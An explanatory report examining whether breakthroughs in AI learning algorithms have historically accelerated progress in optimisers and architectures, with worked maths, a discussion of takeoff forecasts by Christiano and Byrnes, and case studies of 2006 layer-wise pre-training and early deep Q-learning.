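# Whether a breakthrough in learning algorithms would speed up progress in AI optimisers and architectures

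## The claim and how past cases can test it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the system does its task well. The learning algorithm determines what the network learns from and what counts as doing well, the optimiser is the rule for changing the weights, and the architecture is the layout of the network. Researchers work on all three, often in separate teams. One idea about the future of AI is that a breakthrough in learning algorithms would quickly lead to better optimisers and architectures. Several new learning algorithms have caught on since 2006, so we can check whether anything like this has happened before.

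### One small network

For example, a network that plays noughts and crosses can take nine numbers as input, one for each square: 1 for the network's own mark, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. These inputs feed 20 intermediate units, which feed nine outputs, and the program plays the free square with the highest output. The network has 389 weights, counting one for each connection and one offset for each intermediate and output unit.

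The architecture here is a single layer of 20 units, each connected to every square. Adding a second layer would change it, as would making the network treat a rotated board the same as the original.

The learning algorithm is the training signal and objective, together with the procedure that turns experience or data into that signal. For a game-playing network, one option is to collect a strong player's games and penalise the network whenever it gives a low score to the move the player made. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network plays the games itself and receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a player's games to infer the reward the player seems to be pursuing, such as winning fast or never losing. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the network sees the results of only some games,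 perhaps one in ten, and has to learn what it can from the others.

For any of these objectives, calculus gives a gradient, which lists how fast the objective changes as each of the 389 weights moves. The optimiser uses the gradient to change the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, w ← w − ηg, where η is the step size. Adam, a common alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale that weight's step. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as one matrix and evens out the update across its directions. None of these rules refers to noughts and crosses or to where the objective came from. An engineer can therefore swap the learning algorithm and leave the rest alone, and it isn't obvious that a breakthrough in one part would help the others.

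Much of the literature uses "algorithm" more broadly than this report does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to include architectures, optimisers, learning-rate schedules and the balance between data and network size. Published estimates of "algorithmic progress" in this broader sense mostly measure optimisers and architectures, and provide little evidence about learning algorithms as defined here.

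### What the claim says, and why alignment researchers might care

The claim is that soon after someone finds a substantially better learning algorithm, it causes optimisers and architectures for prosaic AI to improve faster than they otherwise would have. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), uses "prosaic AI" to mean advanced AI that people build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. The claim has no canonical statement, so this wording is a reconstruction and not any particular author's.

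The claim predicts follow-on gains, which are improvements beyond what the new learning algorithm achieves by itself. Suppose a new objective reaches the old performance with a tenth of the compute when used with the old optimiser and network, and with a thirtieth when both are redesigned. The follow-on gain is a factor of three. If the redesign saved no further compute, there would be no follow-on gain, even though the new objective had cut compute tenfold.

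In 2016 Christiano gave a reason to think that alignment research could start before people learned the remaining details of how to build prosaic AI, such as its model architectures and optimisation strategies. He argued that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of these details. He added that even if every possible set of details needed its own, completely different alignment method, researchers could bet on the most likely set. Knowing the right set in advance would then speed up their work by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely set. At p = 0.4, the speed-up is at most 2.5 times. He thought large-scale architectural decisions were the details most likely to be critical, and there are relatively few of those to choose from.

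If he is right, follow-on gains would leave the content of alignment work mostly intact but cut the time available for it. A new learning algorithm could upset alignment plans more than the better optimisers that came after it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he described alignment as understanding how to align particular algorithms, and said "it's potentially a different game for different algorithms", though with many subproblems in common. If the claim is true, capabilities would also rise faster, because the follow-on gains would add to those from the new algorithm.

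### Three routes from a learning algorithm to better designs

A new learning algorithm could most directly speed up work on optimisers and architectures by making the existing ones a poor fit. Engineers chose those because they worked with today's objectives. If the noughts-and-crosses network switches from copying a strong player to reinforcement learning, its training data starts to come from its own play, so every update alters the next batch of games. Positions from the same game also resemble one another. The reward arrives only at the end, after moves that may have had nothing to do with the result, which makes the gradient noisy. A step size that suited copying may now make training fail. Since nobody has yet looked for settings and architectures that suit the new objective, the first people to look should find easy fixes. These gains should come early and then run out, and many should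 do little for the old objective.

A breakthrough could also speed up progress by attracting people and money. Some of the researchers drawn in by a visible success will work on optimisers and architectures. Their findings need not be specific to the new objective and may speed up older methods just as much. This supports the claim less strongly than gains that arise because existing optimisers and architectures fit the new objective badly, since a popular product or a cheap new chip could attract the same researchers. An exciting learning algorithm may also slow progress by drawing people away from architecture research.

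More dramatic forecasts depend on automated search, in which researchers use the better learner to look for better designs. Gains could feed directly into further gains only through such a search, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how the resulting burst of growth stalls when a component that AI does not help to improve becomes the bottleneck.

### How much is there left to find?

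How large and how fast the follow-on gains could be depends on which side is right in an older disagreement about how machine learning improves. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, describes the disagreement in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. On one view, which we can call the ceiling view, people who try to do something in machine learning very soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On the other, the long-haul view, there are many improvements still to find, which take many thousands of person-years to discover and together make a difference of orders of magnitude.

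Byrnes associates the ceiling view with Christiano and quotes a remark he made in 2018. Christiano imagined giving smart graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, including its software tools, hardware and data. He thought it "pretty plausible" that 20 good ones could get nearly to the state of the art in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and RL within three years. That is 60 person-years of work for progress that took the field 27 calendar years. If he was right, a lack of computers and data held the field back for much of that time. But the remark is a guess about an experiment that nobody can run, and even if the students got most of the way, a field may well need a long time for its last tenfold improvement.

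Both views allow for follow-on gains. On the ceiling view, a new objective opens a gap between current designs and the best possible ones, and researchers close most of it within a year or two, for a modest total gain. On the long-haul view, the new objective adds many things to discover, so the gains in the first few years are a small part of the eventual total. The total after three years may be about the same in both cases. A field that improves fivefold in its first year and then slowly reaches sixfold has gained nearly as much as one that improves 1.8-fold every year (1.8³ ≈ 5.8). A test therefore has to compare the gains in each year and what happens afterwards.

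Byrnes holds the ceiling view except for changes of paradigm, where people do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. The exception matters a great deal to him because he expects a sudden change of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the human cortex, which he considers a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

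Two estimates turn this into an argument for a sudden takeoff. First, Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the right algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. Experiments would then be cheap and quick to repeat, and tens of thousands of people could run them. Second, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work from the point where the new kind of AI first looks impressive. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built on language models, puts the figure in the millions. As always on the ceiling view, the field gets near its limit fast, but here the limit lies far above human ability. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves.

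One objection is that if so powerful a method existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. His premise that language models will not reach superintelligence is also very much a minority position. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think those models are on a smooth path towards it. The prediction that training would be cheap also rests on a guess about the brain's computations. Even with an efficient algorithm, a learner may need a lot of expensive trial and error in the real world.

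Byrnes's prediction about timing is the part of his argument that helps assess the claim about optimisers and architectures. In his scenario, tuning after the breakthrough is quick because little is needed, and nearly all of the jump comes from the learning algorithm. Past cases can show whether tuning has been quick before, but they are weaker evidence about a takeoff because none was a paradigm change on the scale he has in mind.

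### Measuring a gain

Comparing improvements requires a common unit. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced one, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Gundlach and colleagues define it as the function f(C) for which a new method A′, trained with compute C/f(C), performs as well as an old method A trained with compute C. If the old method needs 1,000 units of compute and the new one needs 250 to reach the same performance, the gain at that scale is 4.

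Estimates of the gain from an improvement often come from published results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* looks for cases where a smaller model with the improvement beats a larger model without it, ideally where the two are otherwise the same. If the larger model took five times as much compute, the gain is at least fivefold. With enough models of different sizes, one can instead fit a curve to the results of the unimproved models and read off how much compute they would have needed to match the improved ones.

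Writing the gain as f(C), and not as a single number, allows it to change with scale. Suppose that the old method's error, above a floor that neither method can get below, falls as aC^(−α), and the new method's as bC^(−β). Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α = β, the power of C disappears and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts innovations similarly, into those that help about equally at small and large compute budgets and those that help mainly at large ones. An experiment on a small model can miss the second kind.

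The unit does not suit every comparison. For a robot or a game-playing agent, experience may be scarcer than compute, so the relevant ratio is sample efficiency, based on how many episodes each method needs. A new learning algorithm may also do things that the old one cannot do at any budget, in which case f(C) is undefined. Byrnes includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among the changes that efficiency does not really capture. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disagreed, arguing that a smaller model with such training can match a larger one without it. This objection is reasonable wherever a larger model can reach the same performance without that training.

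### A jump is not an acceleration

Several published estimates of the yearly improvement in language model efficiency are around 3x, though Byrnes argues that they measure different things and that some are misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency grows 3x a year and someone finds a method with a one-time gain of 10x. This moves the field about 2.1 years ahead of schedule, since ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1. Three years later, efficiency is 270 times its starting level instead of 27. But the yearly rate is still 3x, so the lead stays at 2.1 years.

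Suppose instead that there is no jump, but the yearly rate rises from 3x to 5x. After three years the field is at 125 times its starting level, well short of the 270 times reached with the jump. It overtakes the field that had the jump after about four and a half years, and the gap then keeps growing. Comparing only the totals at year three would therefore give the wrong ranking for forecasts beyond that point.

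"Speeding up progress" could mean a temporary gain or a lasting rise in the rate of progress. If existing optimisers and architectures fit a new learning algorithm badly, fixing that should produce a jump or a short burst of small gains. A lasting rise would need a lasting cause, such as a permanently larger research community or automated search that keeps running.

A gain that depends on scale can be mistaken for an acceleration. The gain from the method above grows as C^(1/6), and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1x a year. At that pace, the measured gain over the old method rises by about 27% a year (4.1^(1/6) ≈ 1.27), even with no new ideas after the first. A chart of efficiency against time would show steady progress, which a reader could easily credit to follow-on discoveries.

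### How often technologies jump

Before looking at AI, it helps to know how common sudden jumps are in technology generally. The research group AI Impacts collected 38 historical trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 in five years made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

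AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%. It treats that share as a loose upper bound because the group looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Averaged over time, the rate was about one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years. Software seems to have progressed even more smoothly. Grace had earlier compared chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth.

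The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, showed no jump of even ten years' progress. Ten years is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. Where efficiency triples every year, it means a gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000x, and a 10x gain counts as only 2.1 years. The survey is therefore good evidence against expecting enormous jumps, but almost no evidence about gains of the size that matter here.

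In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change came together with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking, but it gives the claim some initial plausibility, because it suggests that faster progress after a jump is not unusual.

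*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by contrast, argues that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already pushing hard, and that a jump in one subproblem often fails to advance the field as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise calls sudden, broad improvements in algorithms rare without ruling them out. It also warns that gains may be delayed, because some innovations show their benefits only at large scale and others need work before they run well on existing hardware. A reasonable starting expectation is a modest follow-on gain, with a lower chance of a lasting acceleration and a real possibility that some gains arrive late.

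### Four questions for every case

The test uses eight cases, from the deep networks of 2006 to the AI research agents of 2026. It includes semi-supervised learning and inverse reinforcement learning regardless of whether they support the claim. Most of the other cases are famous because they led to good results, so the set is biased towards the claim, just as AI Impacts' set of trends was biased towards jumps. If even these cases show little speed-up, that is strong evidence against the claim.

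The first question about each past case is what was new in the learning algorithm. Famous systems usually combined several new ideas, and if the advance was in the architecture from the start, there was no breakthrough in learning algorithms whose effects could be studied.

The next step is to look at what changed in optimisers and architectures within about three years. That limit is a judgement: it gives research groups time to react and publish but is still short enough to count as "quickly". It can miss slow gains, and it may be too short to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster rate of progress.

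The best evidence for how large a gain was at equal compute and data is an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component and measures the loss. Even good ablations need careful interpretation, because Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from individual components overstated their combined gain.

Finally, other causes could explain the change. Faster chips, bigger datasets and rising budgets all arrived in the same years as the new learning algorithms, and some of the designs that followed were already being developed. One check is to try the new optimiser or architecture with the old learning algorithm. If it helps only with the new algorithm, the natural explanation is that earlier designs suited that algorithm badly. If it helps equally with both, someone might have found it without the new algorithm, so support for the claim has to come from the dates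 and from what the design's inventors were trying to fix.

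## Layer-by-layer pre-training and the deep networks of 2006 to 2015

In 2006, researchers found a way to train networks with several hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output. Over the next nine years, deep networks became the standard tool for recognising images, and the methods for training them changed almost completely. This history is weaker evidence than it looks that a better learning algorithm brings better optimisers and architectures, because the main improvements took four years or more to arrive and most of them worked just as well without the 2006 method.

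### Why deep networks were hard to train

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the output and moves back towards the input, one layer at a time. In the notation of Fleuret's lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, one step looks like this:

∂ℓ/∂x⁽ˡ⁾ = (W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)ᵀ [σ′(s⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾) ⊙ ∂ℓ/∂x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾]

Here ℓ is the error, x⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l, and W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ holds the weights that lead to the next layer. Those weights produce the sums s⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, and an activation function σ, with slope σ′, turns each sum into an output. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

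At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by weights and by the slopes of the activation functions. A common activation function was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and whose slope is never more than 1/4. In a chain of single units whose weights all equal 1, five layers shrink the gradient to at most (1/4)⁵, or about a thousandth of its size. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The layers nearest the input hardly change, so the later layers have to work with nearly random features. Larger weights can offset the shrinking, but they also push units into the flat ends of the sigmoid (saturation), where the slope is close to zero.

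Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, had worked with backpropagation since the 1980s. But in fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, adding layers usually didn't help and often made results worse.

### Training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), avoided the problem by giving each layer its own training signal. Their building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which connects a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units in both directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the first RBM's visible units represent the pixels.

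The program shows the RBM an image and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted input. It then runs the connections backwards to reconstruct the image, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the image − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction,

where vᵢ is a pixel, hⱼ is a hidden unit and the brackets denote an average. A connection gets stronger if its two ends are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions. No labels are necessary.

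Next, the program freezes these weights, passes all the images through the layer and uses the hidden units' outputs as data for a second RBM. It repeats this for each further layer. Hinton and his co-authors also gave the labels to the top RBM and then adjusted all the layers together with a slower procedure. In later work, researchers usually fine-tuned the layers with ordinary backpropagation on labelled examples.

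The new element was clearly a learning algorithm, with an objective that needs no labels and applies to one layer at a time. A network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights misread 1.25% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best networks trained with backpropagation alone, without tailoring to the task, misread 1.5%. This gain of 25 images was too small to change the field by itself, but the result mattered because it suggested that deep networks were worth another try.

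### What pre-training contributed

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, using up to 400 random starting points for each design. Without pre-training, the error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, and the group could not train five-layer networks effectively. With pre-training, the error fell steadily up to four layers and rose at five, and it depended much less on the starting point.

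Pre-training may have helped only by leaving the weights at a convenient size. To test this, the group measured the distribution of weights after pre-training and drew new starting weights at random from it. In networks with two hidden layers, this reduced the average error from 1.77% to 1.69%, while real pre-training reduced it to 1.37%. The size of the weights therefore explained at most about a fifth of the benefit, and the smaller reduction was not statistically significant.

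Another possibility was that pre-training acted as regularisation, stopping the network from fitting accidental details of its training examples. Several results suggested this. Pre-trained networks did better on new digits than networks without pre-training that had the same training error. The deeper pre-trained networks often ended with a higher training error despite better test results. Pre-training also harmed networks with very small layers, as expected if it restricts networks that already have little capacity.

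But a regulariser should matter less as data grows. The group tested this on a practically endless supply of digits, which a program produced by distorting MNIST images. Each pre-trained network received 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with them, and each ordinary network received 10 million with labels. The benefit of pre-training did not fade, and with this much data a pre-trained network even had a lower error on its own training examples, which suggests that pre-training helped the optimisation too. The group proposed that early updates steer a network into a region of weights that it never leaves, and that pre-training leads it to a better one.

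This is close to a comparison at equal compute, and it favours pre-training. But the baseline was the ordinary training of the time, which soon improved. If pre-training mostly provided a good starting point and some regularisation, other methods might provide both with less compute.

### Six changes, from 2010 to 2015

Optimisers and architectures changed little in the first three years. Much of the best-known work on deep networks from 2007 to 2009 changed pre-training, for example by replacing RBMs with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. A few people tried new activation functions in 2009, but the lasting changes to optimisers and architectures came later.

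**Initialisation.** In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why training from random weights worked so much worse than newer methods. They found that in deep sigmoid networks the last hidden layer's outputs quickly got stuck near 0. A network with four hidden layers took about 100 passes over the data to start recovering, and one with five never did. Pre-trained networks did not have this problem.

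The tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1, avoided this problem, but the usual starting weights were too small for it. Near zero, tanh(x) is approximately x, so a layer with n inputs multiplies the variance of the signal by n·Var(w). The standard method drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives n·Var(w) = 1/3. In layers of equal width, the variance of the gradient also falls to a third at each layer, so five layers reduce it 243-fold.

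To keep the forward signal steady, the variance of the weights should be 1/n_in, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer. To keep the gradient steady on the way back, it should be 1/n_out, where n_out is the number of outputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised:

Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

In practice, one draws each weight uniformly between ±√(6/(n_in + n_out)), which adds no compute to training. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) reports that better initialisation greatly narrowed the gap between pre-trained and purely supervised networks.

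**Rectified linear units (2010–2011).** A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, s). Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the slopes along a path of active units no longer shrink the gradient. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton reported promising results with such units in RBMs, the building blocks of pre-training. Models of brain circuits had used similar units in the 1990s, but deep learning adopted them through work on pre-training.

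**Dropout (2012).** In each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them. No unit can then depend on particular other units being present, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training examples. At test time all the units are on, with their outputs scaled to compensate. Dropout therefore provided some of the regularisation that Erhan and his co-authors had credited to pre-training.

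**Adam (2014).** Plain SGD uses the same step size for every weight, which is awkward if gradients are a thousand times larger in one layer than in another. With m and v for Adam's running averages of the gradient g and of its square, the rule at step t is

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

where m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). These corrections are there because both averages start at zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step, a weight with gradient 1 and a weight with gradient 0.001 both move by about η. Adam combines momentum, which dates from the 1960s, with a way of scaling steps that had come from research on online learning. Neither idea came out of pre-training. Adam later became the usual baseline for newer optimisers such as Muon.

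As the early layers of a network change during training, the inputs to later layers shift and stretch. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, takes each unit's inputs across the small batch of examples used in an update, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps signals in a useful range throughout training, whereas a good initialisation does so only at the start.

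**Residual connections (2015).** Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, even with batch normalisation, so overfitting could not be the reason. They changed each block of layers to output x + F(x) instead of F(x), where x is the block's input. If changing x would not help, training can push F(x) close to zero, so the block passes x along nearly unchanged. The gradient also has a direct route back through the x term. This made networks with more than 100 layers practical, and later Go programs used the same design.

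Only Adam is strictly an optimiser. Rectified units, batch normalisation and residual connections change the architecture, initialisation sets the starting weights, and dropout temporarily alters the network during training.

### How pre-training became optional

The clearest test of whether these changes needed pre-training is in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio. They trained tanh and ReLU networks on four sets of images, with and without pre-training. The test errors were:

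| Images | Training examples | Tanh, no pre-training | Tanh, pre-training | ReLU, no pre-training | ReLU, pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
| NISTP distorted characters | about 82 million | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |
| NORB toys | 233,172 | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |

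Pre-training reduced the error of tanh networks on all four datasets. It helped ReLU networks a little on the two small datasets but made no real difference on the two large ones. On the large datasets, a ReLU network without pre-training beat a tanh network with it, and switching from tanh to ReLU takes only one line of code.

AlexNet convinced most people in image recognition that deep networks didn't need unsupervised pre-training. This convolutional network, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. It beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). It used rectified units and dropout, and learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs. Its designers left out unsupervised pre-training to keep their experiments simple, though they expected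 it to help. The winning networks of the following years also left it out.

Pre-training remained useful in some settings. Glorot and his co-authors found that ReLU networks could benefit from it when unlabelled data was plentiful. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) reports that it had a strong effect on fully connected networks classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. It is therefore fair to call pre-training unnecessary for convolutional networks with plenty of labels, which were soon used for nearly all image recognition, but not for every network.

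Pre-training supports the claim about learning algorithms in an unusual way. It drew attention to a neglected problem, and some of the people who studied that problem found better solutions. Those solutions did not need the new pre-training objective, so the gains cannot have come from adapting optimisers and architectures to it.

### How large the later gains were

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image networks and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2019 the number fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet because it learned in 11 times fewer passes over the data, although each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached the full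 44-fold reduction with 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass.

Architectures seem to be the main source of this gain. Hernandez and Brown trained their own networks using SGD with momentum, and these had already reached a 25-fold saving by 2018, so Adam played no part in that saving. They attribute the savings to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections, better-chosen network sizes and automated architecture search. They ran only a few ablations, so this attribution rests more on informed judgement than on measurement. They cite a 14-fold saving from batch normalisation in one Google image network. In the small language models that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the choice of normalisation saved less than a factor of two, so the effect depends heavily on the network.

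The total is also somewhat uncertain. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. But the calculation also leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, because nobody knows how much those methods would have needed to match its accuracy.

A different method gives a faster rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the published results of image networks, with compute, data and year as inputs. They estimate that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would give a gain of about 650x and halving every 25 months about 10x, so the interval includes the 44x result.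 Their central estimate is higher partly because the 44x result uses AlexNet's accuracy as its target, which is low by later standards. Harder targets make algorithms look more important, because an old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach them, or may be unable to reach them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still uses the vision estimate, alongside others for language models, and notes that sources' estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

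Neither vision estimate can show that progress sped up after 2006, since both start from AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume a constant rate of improvement, and warn that their data is too poor to test this. AlexNet learned from labels in the ordinary way, without pre-training, so its successors' gains count as follow-on gains from pre-training only if the work of 2006 is why people returned to deep networks.

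### Rebuilding a network from 1989

A smaller experiment separates the effects of methods and data more clearly. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had used in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. The original had 9,760 adjustable weights and took three days to train on 7,291 images, using a workstation. Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. Because the original images seem to be lost, he made a substitute set of the same size from MNIST.

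He then modernised the training one step at a time, without adding any images:

| Version | Passes over the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Published result, 1989 | 23 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt network | 23 | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure (cross-entropy) | 23 | 4.38% |
| With AdamW, a variant of Adam | 23 | 3.59% |
| With images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| With dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% |

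Modern methods reduced the error by 61%. The largest single drop came from shifting the images, which gets more out of the same data without changing the optimiser or architecture. Switching to AdamW, together with the mild regulariser that came with it, cut the error by 0.79 percentage points. Replacing tanh with rectified units made little difference by itself, as one might expect in a network this shallow. Batch normalisation and residual connections mainly help much larger networks.

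The improved training made 80 passes instead of 23, which takes about three and a half times as long. In 1989 it would have taken nearly 12 days. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore not quite right to describe the change as an improvement without additional compute.

Karpathy also tried about seven times as much data, 50,000 images. Error fell to 2.74% with the old methods and 1.25% with the modern ones. The extra data removed 1.35 percentage points of error under the old methods, but only 0.34 under the modern ones. The gains from data and methods overlap, so the amount credited to data depends on whether it is added before or after the modern methods.

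### Did chips and ImageNet do the work?

The main rival explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) and large labelled datasets made deep networks succeed, and would have done so without the breakthrough of 2006. Karpathy makes a good case for this in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. He writes that LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's architecture and training "extremely recognizable". He credits much of the progress to the engineers who made chips faster and cheaper, the software that let researchers program GPUs, and the image search and paid online workers that helped build ImageNet. LeCun also writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

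This does not explain the 2006 result, because MNIST was already years old, the network was small, and ImageNet did not appear until 2009. It also does not explain the better initialisation and the switch to rectified units, which had worked well on small images before AlexNet. The researchers who introduced those two changes wrote that they were following up the success of pre-training. The changes are the best examples of improvements that the new learning algorithm helped to cause, even though they came a year or two after the three-year limit.

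Chips and data explain much more of the leap in 2012. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which would have been impractical for a small academic group without GPUs. But AlexNet also differed from a 1989 network in using rectified units and dropout.

Faster chips and more images cannot directly explain the 44-fold saving after 2012, because it is measured in operations and the dataset stayed the same. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, to algorithms and 35% to compute, with the same amount of training data for both. But hardware and data may have mattered a great deal indirectly. GPUs made it practical to train the large networks in which batch normalisation and residual connections are useful. ImageNet gave everyone the same test, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* says that dropout and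 batch normalisation caught on because they did well on it. Private investment in AI start-ups also rose, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite.

The link between the 2006 work on pre-training and the later changes is therefore weak. Pre-training kept a small group of researchers working on deep networks, including Hinton, whose group later produced dropout and AlexNet. This may have brought the later changes forward by some years. But anyone who trained large convolutional networks on ImageNet with fast GPUs would have run into the problems that batch normalisation and residual connections solve, whether or not they had heard of layer-by-layer pre-training.

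## Game-playing agents after deep Q-learning and self-play

Game-playing programs improved much faster than image networks had after 2006. By late 2017, a program needed almost 30 times less play to match the best Atari program of early 2015. In 2019, one programmer trained a superhuman Go program with about a fiftieth of the compute that an earlier project had used. Both advances followed new learning algorithms, as we would expect if a breakthrough in learning algorithms sped up progress in optimisers and architectures. But most of the measured gains came from further changes to the learning algorithms, and some of the most useful network designs came from image recognition.

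### Learning Atari games from pixels

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from the late 1980s, estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward a program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ slightly below 1. If the action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, then Q(s, a) should equal the target

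y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 5, the target is 5.95. If the current estimate is 5, training moves it up.

Because the target contains the program's own estimates, errors can compound. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did very well with a similar method in the 1990s, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that the estimates never settle. Most of the field then turned to linear models, which have better convergence guarantees.

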